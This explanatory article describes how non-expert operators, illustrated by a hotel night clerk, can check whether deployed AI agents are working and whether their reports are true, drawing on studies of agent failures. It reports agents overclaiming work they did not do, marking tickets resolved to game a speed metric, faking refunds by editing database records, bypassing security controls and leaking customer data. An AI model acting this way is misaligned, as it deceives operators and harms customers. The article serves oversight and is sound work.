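# How non-expert operators can inspect deployed AI agents

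## Agents, their operators, and the failures operators meet

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using other software. For example, an agent can look up a hotel booking, cancel it and refund the money, while a chatbot can only explain the cancellation policy. Businesses now run agents for jobs like this in places where nobody on the staff could repair one or explain how it works. Whoever is on duty still has to tell whether the agent is doing its job and decide what to do when it isn't.

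Suppose a small hotel uses an agent to answer guests' messages, change bookings and issue refunds at all hours. From eleven at night, the only employee in the building is a clerk who knows the booking system and the card terminal well but has no training in AI or software. The company that sold the hotel its agent answers email only during office hours.

### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent can only produce text. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?*, an explainer from a company that sells this kind of software, describes the harness, the ordinary program around the model that turns its text into actions. The harness passes a request to the model. If the reply is formatted as a command, the harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the command and adds the result to the history that the model reads next. These commands to outside software are called tool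 calls. The process repeats until the model indicates that it is done.

Suppose a guest writes that the airline has cancelled her flight and she wants her €140 deposit back. The model first produces a request to look up her reservation, and the harness queries the booking system and returns the dates and the rate. The model then produces a request for a €140 refund, which the harness sends to the payment company, and the harness returns a confirmation or an error. Finally, the model writes to the guest that her money is on its way. The model generates this message the same way it generates all its other output, and nothing in the loop forces the message to agree with the earlier results. The model's output also ends the loop, so by default "finished" means only that the model has written that the task is done.

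The harness records each run in a trace. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a trace as the complete record of an attempt at a task, including the model's outputs and reasoning, the tool calls and their results. A trace therefore contains both evidence from outside the model, such as the payment company's error code, and the model's own explanation of what it is doing, which may be wrong.

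Anthropic also separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end its trace with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The system of record is where somebody can look up the outcome. For the hotel's refunds it is the payment company's ledger, and for room changes it is the booking system. The clerk can read both without knowing anything about language models.

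### Developer, operator, customer

The developer built the agent and can change it. The operator runs it day to day and is responsible for its work. At one in the morning, the operator is the clerk. The guest is the customer. She sees only the messages the agent sends her, and she will come to the desk after breakfast if the money hasn't arrived.

"Operator" has other meanings in documents that a hotel might consult. Under the EU's AI Act, an "operator" can be the company that develops a system, the organisation that uses it, an importer or a distributor, among others (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act calls the hotel a "deployer", meaning a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, and the developer a "provider". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses "operators" for those who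 develop products on Anthropic's platform and "users" for those who interact with the products. If the hotel's agent ran on Claude, the operator in this sense would be the software vendor. A clerk who reads in a manual that "the operator can adjust the agent's permissions" should check which meaning applies.

### Inspection in use, and testing before release

Inspection means finding out what condition an agent is in, and whether its results are correct, while it is in use. Most of the well-developed methods for checking agents are meant for use before that. Anthropic's guide covers automated tests that developers run without real users. In its refund example, the developer specifies in advance the end state that counts as success (the ticket resolved, the refund processed) and the tool calls that must appear in the trace, including an identity check and a refund of no more than 100. A program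 then compares the run with these requirements.

Nobody wrote down beforehand what should happen to this guest's booking, so the clerk has no such answer key. The hotel also cannot rerun the case to check whether the result was a fluke, because the second run would issue a second refund.

An agent that scores well before release can still fail in use, because its behaviour varies from one run to the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the hotel's agent handled 98% of requests correctly and dealt with twenty a night, the chance of a night without any error would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, assuming that errors are independent, which would leave at least one mistake for somebody to find on roughly one night in three.

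Large organisations struggle with this too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with staff of more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It gives three reasons for monitoring a system after release: to confirm that it works in real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs, and to find the side effects of using it somewhere new. Its six categories of monitoring cover whether the system still works as intended, service, quality for the people using it, security, legal compliance, and whether it "promotes human flourishing". The clerk's concerns fall almost entirely within the first few. Some of the experts' difficulties were surprisingly basic. One attendee found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly. Another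 warned that an organisation short of AI experts would end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", a risk for the hotel, which has no AI experts.

### What users report

Developers have their own catalogues of agent faults. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sort faults by type, symptom and root cause, and they checked their scheme by surveying people who build or maintain agents. Respondents liked its separation of faults in the model's reasoning from faults in the tools and infrastructure. That division is sensible for someone who can inspect the agent's internals, but an operator sees a fault through its effects, such as a guest who hasn't received a refund.

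*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, gives the fullest account from that side. The researchers looked for what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out the task. A case can count even if the task succeeds, as when the agent did something along the way that the user would have forbidden. The study excludes service outages, slow responses and plain inability to do the work. That makes sense for a study of agents' conduct, but operators will certainly meet these problems too, and may not be able to tell them apart from delegation failures.

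The researchers collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a first list of categories by hand from 120 posts, then had a language model search progressively larger samples for missing categories, which added six. A language model then classified all the posts and found 4,367 that described at least one failure, with 6,623 separate failures among them. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

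| Group | Share of instances | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%); spends far more than the task warrants (9.1%); stops before the work is done (4.5%) |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Breaks an explicit instruction (13.0%); departs from the agreed course (11.5%); plans work nobody wanted (1.8%); keeps to a plan that events have overtaken (0.5%) |
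| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its own actions (10.3%), the state of what it is working on (3.2%), the tools it has (3.1%) or what its sources contain (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Takes on work outside the task (7.5%); takes a consequential step without asking (4.2%); bypasses a security control (1.3%); asks when it should proceed (1.2%); acts outside its role (0.8%); hands work to sub-agents beyond what the user allowed (0.6%) |
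| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Overstates its certainty (3.6%); gives way to the user against the evidence (1.4%); flatters or apologises too much (1.3%); grades its own work too kindly (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Passes the check without doing the job |

Most of the posts concern programming, but some of the cases would apply to the hotel almost unchanged. One user's agent replied with real customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. Another team judged its support agent by how fast it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix.

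The researchers generated one instructive scenario from such reports for their later survey. An agent had been processing refunds correctly through a payment service when the business changed its access keys, a routine security measure. The payment service began returning errors, and the agent started editing the refund records directly in the database. The records showed refunds although no money had moved, and this continued for the rest of the batch until the owner found it in an audit. A clerk who checked only the business's own database would have found every refund in order, so the system of record for money has to be the one through which the money moves.

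The percentages in the table are shares of complaints and don't measure how often agents fail. People choose what to post, and they post what annoyed or alarmed them. Nearly half of the failure posts (1,989) came from a single community, devoted to Claude. In a test against human readers on 95 posts, the classifier was right about 95% of the time when it assigned a label, and it found about 66% of the labels the readers assigned. Only 25 of those posts were drawn at random. The classifier had already tagged the rest, so the test is weak evidence about failures it missed entirely. Finding out how often agents misreport their work requires controlled measurement.

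Changes over time are a little more informative, because the same biases presumably apply from month to month. The share of adherence failures, which include ignored instructions, fell from 31.43% to 20.65% over the eighteen months, while the share of termination and resource failures rose by an average of 0.60 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models became better at following instructions, users gave them longer jobs, in which they could more easily run on and waste money. That seems plausible, but because the shares add up to 100%, a real fall in one kind of complaint would raise the other kinds' shares even if nothing else had changed.

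### What users notice

To learn how often people meet these failures, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026. Participants first described, unprompted, a time when an agent had let them down. They then read five scenarios of about 150 words, each covering a different one of the 23 categories. For each scenario, they said whether the failure had happened to them, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and whether they would delegate such a task again.

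When relying on memory alone, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific event that counted as a delegation failure, and together their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. When shown the scenarios, participants reported experience of all 23. For example, nobody mentioned excessive flattery and apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. The Reddit ranking was also essentially uncorrelated with the ranking based on participants' reported experience (0.031). A hotel manager who asks the night staff whether the agent gave any trouble is relying on unaided memory, and would probably get better answers by showing them a short list of concrete examples.

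Participants rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, which is the most important result for inspection. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Bypassing a security control was rated most severe, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information at 4.14. An agent wrongly describing its own tools was rated 1.83 for severity. Taking consequential steps without asking and misreporting completed actions were both rated severe and hard to notice, and these two should particularly concern a hotel whose agent can issue refunds.

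Some of that correlation may come from who did the rating. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than participants who only thought it plausible. Only 5 of 17 raters had met a security bypass and 1 of 14 a leak, so most of the raters in those categories were imagining the failure, which seems to raise severity scores and lower noticeability scores. The experience figures also leave out failures that participants never noticed. Only 4 of 17 reported an agent that passed a check without doing the job, which could mean that the failure is rare or that it usually goes unnoticed.

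The basic pattern is still believable, because an operator can see flattery on the screen but not a changed permission. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of chat conversations, makes the same distinction. It calls a failure visible when the user reacts to it, by correcting the system or repeating the request, and invisible when the user misses it and "walks away with a false sense of success". If a guest thanks the agent for a refund that never went through, the failure is invisible to both the guest and the clerk who reads the thank-you note.

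All of these ratings come from small groups, 14 to 17 people for each category, and from people unlike a night clerk. Of the participants, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and most used agents daily. Their remedies reflect this background. One participant ran a command that lists every line of code the agent had changed, discarded the changes with another command, and did the job by hand. The longer-term remedy participants proposed most often was rewording the agent's instructions (36%). They tended to propose checking the work themselves after misrepresentation, and cutting the agent's permissions after it overstepped a boundary. The hotel can do some of this, but it has no command that recalls a message a guest has already read. The survey was not designed to test whether someone without these people's training can supervise an agent at all.

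Research has done little to help with the everyday cases. Mittal and colleagues also searched for benchmarks, surveys, workshops and other signs of an organised research field behind each category, and found 214. Only 20 dealt with an agent acting for a user whose expectations were at stake. Eleven of 17 raters had experienced an agent running on without progress, but there were only three papers on remedies for this, none of which dealt with an agent acting for such a user.

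### The operator's questions

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes two that describe the clerk's position well. The first is limited visibility, where users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next. The second is insufficient control, where they cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it. The clerk might express these failures as four questions.

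The night clerk first needs to know whether the agent is working. It has shown "processing" beside the guest's request for ten minutes, which could mean a slow payment service or an endless loop. The clerk also needs to know whether the agent's report is true. Its message promises a refund, and only the ledger can confirm it. If the ledger shows no refund, the clerk has to find out what is wrong. The cause may be the agent, an expired access key or the payment company, and each calls for a different response. Finally, the clerk needs to know which responses are allowed. The clerk may be able to pause the agent, pay the guest by hand or wake the owner, but someone must decide beforehand which of these a night clerk is allowed to do.

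## Status: running, making progress, finished

When the clerk asks whether the agent is working, the question can be about liveness, progress or outcome. Liveness means that the process is running and responds. Progress means that the task is closer to completion than it was a few minutes ago. Outcome means that the guest's request has been carried out, so the room is free again and €140 is back on her card. Many screens use one green light for all three, but it usually indicates only liveness.

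Suppose the payment company's service is down. The agent requests the refund, gets an error, waits, and tries again until morning. It is running the whole time but makes no progress. On another night, the payment company accepts the request, which is progress, and the agent tells the guest that her money is coming. The run ends normally, but an hour later her bank rejects the transfer because the card has expired, so no money moves.

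The screen can also show a failure when the outcome is right. For example, the refund may go through, but the harness crashes before the model can write to the guest. A clerk who then restarts the task without checking the ledger may refund her twice.

### Signs of life

The usual test of liveness is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals. If the messages stop, something is wrong with the program or the connection to it. A watchdog timer counts down and raises an alarm or restarts the program if the program doesn't reset it before it reaches zero. Both work well on software that freezes, but a looping agent stays active. If the harness resets the timer at every tool call, an agent that requests the same failing refund every twenty seconds will never set off the alarm.

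A missing heartbeat is ambiguous too. HiveMQ's *Monitor Agent Health*, a guide to a platform for running many agents at once, describes a "Stale" status for this case. An orchestrator, the program that starts and supervises the agents, sends regular heartbeats to the central dashboard. When they stop, the dashboard keeps each agent's last known status and marks it as possibly out of date. The agents may be working normally behind a broken network connection, so "Stale" is a poor reason to start a second agent on the same refund.

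### What the words on the screen measure

Other products use fewer status words than HiveMQ. Informatica's *Monitor agents* describes a page that sorts agents into running, faulted and completed. NVIDIA's *Monitor Sandbox Activity and Debug Issues* covers the status command of NemoClaw, which runs an agent in an isolated environment called a sandbox. The command tests whether the agent's process is running and whether the model it uses can answer. NVIDIA's documentation for an earlier version listed three words for the sandbox's state.

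| Product | Word | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ | Pending, Deploying, Starting, Running, Idle, Paused, Stopping, Stopped, Removing | Liveness |
| HiveMQ | Stale | Liveness when last known |
| HiveMQ | Failed, Error | Liveness, and errors the agent reported |
| HiveMQ | Success Rate | Share of work cycles without an error, a weak sign of progress |
| Informatica | Running | Liveness |
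| Informatica | Faulted | Lack of progress: errors prevent completion |
| Informatica | Completed | Liveness: the run is over |
| NVIDIA NemoClaw | Running, stopped, error (earlier version) | Liveness of the sandbox |
| NVIDIA NemoClaw | Unauthorized, unhealthy, unreachable, not probed | Liveness of the connection to the model |

None of these words shows whether the task achieved its intended outcome. "Completed" is probably the most misleading for a clerk, because in ordinary English a completed refund is one the guest has received.

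HiveMQ warns its customers that an agent can show "Running" and still be failing, so its platform assesses health separately. It checks whether the agent's connections work, how many recent cycles ended without an error, whether the model's provider responds, and whether data is arriving. These checks would help the hotel during the payment outage, because a rejected request to an outside service counts as an error and would lower the success rate. They would not help with the expired card, because every step succeeded in that case.

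*Your AI models are healthy* (List, 2026) describes the same problem from the agent builder's side. In one invented example, an agent takes 25 seconds to update a customer's record because it fetches the same information three times and has a model reinterpret a response it already has. Every call succeeds and the dashboard stays green, which could also happen if the agent had updated the wrong customer's record.

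### A stall rule, worked through

Measuring progress directly requires some idea of what the finished task looks like. Looking for signs that progress has stopped is easier, and the most commonly used sign is a repeated tool call. Users need such checks, because running on without progress was among the failures that those surveyed by Mittal and colleagues had experienced most often.

OpenHands, a harness for software agents, has a stall detector that is on by default. It can halt an agent after four identical calls with identical results, three identical calls that end in errors, or six cycles of alternating between two different calls. It also detects repeated messages without any action and repeated failures caused by overfull memory.

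Suppose the hotel's agent makes one call every twenty seconds. In the payment outage, the detector halts it at the third error, forty seconds after the first. If the agent alternates between requesting the refund and looking up the ledger, and gets the same results each time, the detector halts it at the twelfth call, after just under four minutes, which is still much better than waiting until morning.

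The same rule would halt an agent that was behaving properly. If nothing is wrong with a refund but the bank is slow, the agent may check the ledger four times and find "pending" each time. The agent should keep waiting, but the detector would stop it.

The rule misses other loops. The agent might request €140, then €140.00, then €140 with a reason attached, and no two of these calls match. OpenHands also compares the reasoning that accompanies each call, so new wording there may be enough to hide a repeat. The refund might also succeed each time while the agent keeps issuing it. Every payment brings a new confirmation number, so the results differ and the rule never applies. Even if the results matched, the detector would act only after the fourth payment, when the guest had received €560. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists such repeated side effects, along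 with runaway costs, among the dangers of agents whose loops have no effective limit. A payment tool that rejects a second refund on the same booking would protect the hotel better than any stall detector.

Products also differ in what they count as a repeat. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive calls with exactly the same inputs, so one ledger lookup between two refund attempts resets the count. It reminds the model after five such calls and ends the run after eight if they all fail in the same way. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, keeps counting when the agent uses other tools in between, but starts again when the inputs change. The hotel therefore learns very little from a setting called "loop detection" until the vendor explains what it counts.

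### How well repetition predicts failure

An agent that repeats itself often fails. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated when an agent took the same action in the same situation for at least the third time. Across three sets of tasks, 159 of 334 runs contained such steps, and 135 of those runs failed. The success rate of runs with repetition varied widely by task, with 14 of 44 succeeding in a simulated household and 3 of 64 in a map-reading task.

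However, many failures involve no repetition. An agent that gives up early and hands the task back stops before it can loop. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector that scores repeated calls and repeated transitions between tools. It gave a score above zero on 27.2% of failing runs and 14.1% of good ones.

Those rates would produce many false alarms at the hotel. If the agent handles 600 requests a month and gets 98% right, it succeeds 588 times and fails 12 times. A detector with the same rates would flag about 83 of the successes and 3 of the failures. Requiring four repeats before an alarm should reduce the false alarms, though it would presumably also miss more failures. Setting the threshold too low can cancel the detector's benefit. In *CANDID* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, a system that intervened after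 only two repeats completed 33.04% of tasks, against 32.82% for the agent without it. The gain was probably so small because the system kept interrupting legitimate work.

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared a more elaborate repetition rule with their reading of 15 long runs by an agent that operates desktop programs. The rule's results matched their reading on 12 runs. It raised false alarms over legitimately repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches. They conclude that a loop detector needs some evidence of progress, such as a change in the file the agent is supposed to edit.

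### Time and money without results

The hotel's equivalent of the edited file is an entry in the booking system or the payment ledger. A better watchdog timer would reset only when one of these records changes. If the agent had worked on a refund for ten minutes, spending money on the model, and neither record had changed, the clerk would get an alert. This would catch an agent that keeps rewording its request, but it would miss one that pays the same guest repeatedly, because each payment changes the ledger. The timer would also have to pause whenever the agent was waiting for a guest to reply.

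Even a simple limit on the number of steps is useful. Kumar and colleagues ran their agent on 361 tasks, and it fully solved 290 of them, typically in about ten steps. An alarm at step 40 would have gone off in 33.8% of the failures and 6.9% of the successes. Moving the alarm to step 26 would have raised those figures to 46.5% and 14.5%. The researchers chose these thresholds using the same runs, so the alarms might do somewhat worse on new ones.

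Failed tasks also cost more, averaging $0.312 each against $0.085 for solved ones, so the 71 failures accounted for about 47% of spending. List recommends dividing total spending by the number of successful tasks, which here gives about $0.16 per success, compared with $0.13 per task attempted. A hotel can calculate its cost per success each month from its bill if someone has checked which tasks succeeded.

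An alarm of this kind should prompt a person to check the run. Kumar and colleagues simulated stopping every run when their own, more sophisticated monitor raised an alarm. This cut the model's output by 28.3%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3% because some of the agents that looked stuck were about to finish.

### Asking the agent how far it has got

The agent could report where it is in the task. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* by telling customer-service agents to end each message with a label for the current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. They then replayed each conversation and used the state of the simulated system to work out the true stage.

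GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage in more than 90% of checks before they had acted and in 87% to 89% after the task was complete. In the middle of the task they were right in only 6% to 12% of checks, mostly because they named a stage they had already passed. Once the researchers had removed some formatting around its labels, the newer GPT-6 Astra was right in every mid-task check but in only 48.1% of checks after completion, when it tended to report that work remained. A clerk who had learned to interpret one model's progress messages would have to learn again after an upgrade.

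The wording of a job also affects whether an agent falsely reports it finished. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, though the step was still not done. If the hotel's agent has to leave refunds to an accounts office, it may well report a refund as finished as soon as it has passed on the request.

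Open-ended work gives an agent even more room to report progress it hasn't made. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a pilot in which an agent worked in repeated cycles to improve a result measured by simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measurement stayed level or got worse in 56% of them.

### Checking the outcome

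An agent's report that it has finished a task deserves less trust when the task has taken many steps. When Kumar and colleagues' agent declared a task complete within ten steps, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 41% after more than fifty steps.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle faulty or misleading websites. The researchers built 519 tasks on seven websites that they ran themselves. They gave agents each task twice, once on the normal site and once with an alteration such as a temporary error, a decoy record or a false "Saved" message. A competent user could work around every alteration. The researchers scored the data on the site's server at the end, regardless of what the agents claimed.

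The best of six agents that read web pages as text, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 72.1% of the normal tasks and 44.5% of the altered ones. Four of the six ended at least 99% of their altered runs by declaring the task complete. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs declared complete had failed. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of runs complete, but 55% and 58% of those had failed, so their declarations were hardly more reliable.

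In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers intercepted its request and sent back HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, without changing anything on the server. The agent declared the task complete at its fifth step and never opened the order to check whether the return had been recorded. It had passed the same task on the normal site. The six agents received forged responses of this kind in 504 runs and failed 70% of those runs.

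Yin and colleagues put an obstacle in every altered task, so these rates greatly overstate how often agents fail at ordinary work, and newer models may do better. Still, the alterations lowered people's first-attempt success rate by only 10 percentage points on the 140 tasks they tried, while the six agents' rates fell by between 17.9 and 27.6 points on the full set. A stall detector would have helped little, because only 7% of the failures that the researchers could classify for these six agents ended in a loop or a similar breakdown. In 75%, the agent declared the task complete when a required change was missing.

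Their scoring method is a good model for the clerk's check. It requires that every change the task called for is present and that nothing else has changed. For the guest with the cancelled flight, the booking system should show her room released, the payment ledger should show exactly one refund of €140, and any other booking in her name should be unchanged. Checking for other changes matters because in 18% of the six agents' classified failures, the agent did everything required but also altered something it should have left alone. A refund still marked "pending" needs checking again in the morning, in case the bank rejects it.

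### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

An agent can also reach the right outcome and fail to notice. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated this error from premature claims of success. They put 20 models in simulated houses and gave them tasks such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The models saw only a camera image, received no confirmation that an action had worked, and had to end each attempt with a report. The researchers scored the state of the house and the report separately.

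Two models reached the goal about equally often but differed widely in how often they also reported correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of attempts, and in 37.1% it also reported correctly. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 39.9% but also reported correctly in only 17.4%. It never filed a report in 201 of the 399 attempts where it reached the goal, and after reaching a goal it mostly kept moving around the house.

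Claude Sonnet 4 tended to make the opposite error. Its reports contradicted the state of the house in 69.9% of attempts, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.4. Across the ten models analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no measurable progress towards the goal.

Reducing an agent's false reports can leave more of its attempts without any report. When Chen and colleagues began telling the models when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its attempts that ended without any report rose by 8.5 points. Its fully successful attempts rose by only 0.9 points.

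The hotel's agent receives confirmations from the booking system and the payment company, so it should make both errors less often than a model working from camera images alone. But if it keeps running after the refund has gone through, the screen will still show "Running", as it would if the refund had never started, so the clerk has to check the ledger before stopping the agent and paying the guest by hand.

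## What an agent says it has done

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a completion report, a message describing what it did and the result. This is the quickest account for the clerk to read, and on a busy night it may be the only one the clerk reads. For the guest with the cancelled flight, the report might read, "I've cancelled the room, refunded €140 and checked with the payment company that the money has gone out." Any of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

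### How a report can mislead

Suppose the trace shows that the agent cancelled the room and requested the refund but never contacted the payment company again. Its claim to have checked on the refund is an overclaim, meaning a report of work that its trace shows it did not do. It is still an overclaim if the money arrives the next morning, because the agent never checked.

Laksh Advani studied false success, in which an agent claims that a task is complete when the system of record shows that it is not. In the refund to the expired card, for example, the agent's report matched its trace, but the guest got no money.

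An omission leaves unfinished work out of the report. If the agent failed to cancel the room and wrote only "Your refund is on its way", the message would be true, but the hotel would still be holding a room for someone who isn't coming. An admission would mention the problem: "I've refunded the deposit but couldn't cancel the room."

| Term | Content of the report | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
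| Overclaim | Work the agent did not do | The trace |
| Omission | Silence about unfinished work | The request, compared with the trace |
| Admission | A statement of what remains undone | The request, compared with the trace |
| False success | Completion of a task that is not complete | The system of record |
| Invented fact | Something untrue about the world | An outside source |
| Lie | Something the speaker believes is false, said in order to mislead | Evidence of belief and intent |

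If an agent tells a guest about a swimming pool the hotel doesn't have, it has invented a fact, which people often call a hallucination. The clerk needs outside knowledge to catch this, whereas the evidence against an overclaim is in the agent's history. The clerk can't establish the belief and intent that a lie requires, but can identify overclaims, omissions and false successes without knowing why the agent wrote what it did.

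### Measuring overclaims

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench from five file-review tasks: a security audit and an infrastructure review of 100 files each, a decision on whether 221 files of payment software were ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents.

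The researchers did nothing to hinder the agents. Every task fit within the context windows of all eight commercial models (the amount of text each model can take in at once), and the largest task filled 76% of the smallest window. The instructions were neutral and asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review.

To find out what an agent had read, a program identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of those lines appeared in the result of a tool call made by the agent or by a helper it had started. Seeing the file's name was not enough. This standard is generous, since an agent gets credit for a long file after seeing one line of it. An agent asked to review all of next month's bookings would get credit for a booking if it had seen only the guest's arrival time.

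When an agent had left files untouched, a language model judge compared the agent's report with the list of those files. The judge labelled the report an overclaim if it explicitly claimed a full review, an admission if it disclosed the gap, and an omission if it did neither. Smyth and colleagues class overclaims and omissions together as misleading. They ran the judge eight times on each report and got the same label every time for 91.1% of reports. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report was an overclaim or an omission. These results show that the judge was consistent, but not that its labels were correct.

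Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It explicitly claimed full coverage in 409 of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. The first two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, were misleading.

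| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaim | Omission | Admission | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
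| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |

The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 always said something about its coverage, true or false, while Grok-4.6 usually did not mention that its review was incomplete. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead after leaving a review incomplete.

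In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment software, but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and GPT-5.6-terra had never opened 85 of the modules. By contrast, in one run Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

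### What the misleading reports concealed

The researchers planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that skipped files missed 42.0% when they didn't mention it and 58.2% when they falsely claimed a full review.

Agents that admitted an incomplete review had the highest miss rate, at 76.8%. This may be partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. An admission is therefore no sign of good work, but the reader can learn from it that someone still has to look at the rest.

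An agent can also read a file without checking it. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a defective proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported checking the argument line by line. The hotel's agent could similarly open a booking, overlook that the rate is non-refundable, and truthfully report that it had read the booking.

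### When an agent delegates

Some agents can start other agents, called subagents, that each do part of the job and report back. To test the effect of using subagents, the researchers ran six models on the same five tasks, requiring subagents in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600.

Delegation made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. Among incomplete reviews, the number with misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, but the number whose reports admitted the gap fell from 66 to 12, so the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. An operator whose agent delegates would get better reviews and fewer misleading reports, but would hardly ever be told when a review was incomplete.

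One possible reason is that the main agent summarises work it didn't do. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

These rates shouldn't be applied to every job an agent does. The researchers designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. They also made the file collections large and intricate because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent processing a single refund has few chances to skip anything. Comparing 200 bookings with the payment ledger is much more like the OverclaimBench tasks, and is the kind of tedious job a hotel would want to give an agent.

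### Reports from real work

Programmers' everyday sessions with agents give a better idea of how often ordinary reports are wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that programmers had agreed to publish, taking no more than one report per session. They compared the claims in each report with the record of the preceding work and counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record established.

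Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share could be higher because the researchers left a claim unresolved when the evidence was missing. Their definition of an unfaithful claim is broader than overclaiming, since it includes mistaken explanations and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

To see what kinds of claims go wrong, they analysed 339 claims from a separate set of cases, in which a user challenged the agent and the agent conceded the point. Some claims fell into more than one category.

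| Category | Share | Example from the study | What it might look like at the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent sent finished work to the wrong destination | "All charges refunded", when the agent refunded only the deposit |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending items, when the list showed ten | "14 refunds issued", when the ledger shows ten |
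| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Silent audio blamed on one component that no test had isolated | A late refund blamed on the guest's bank without evidence |
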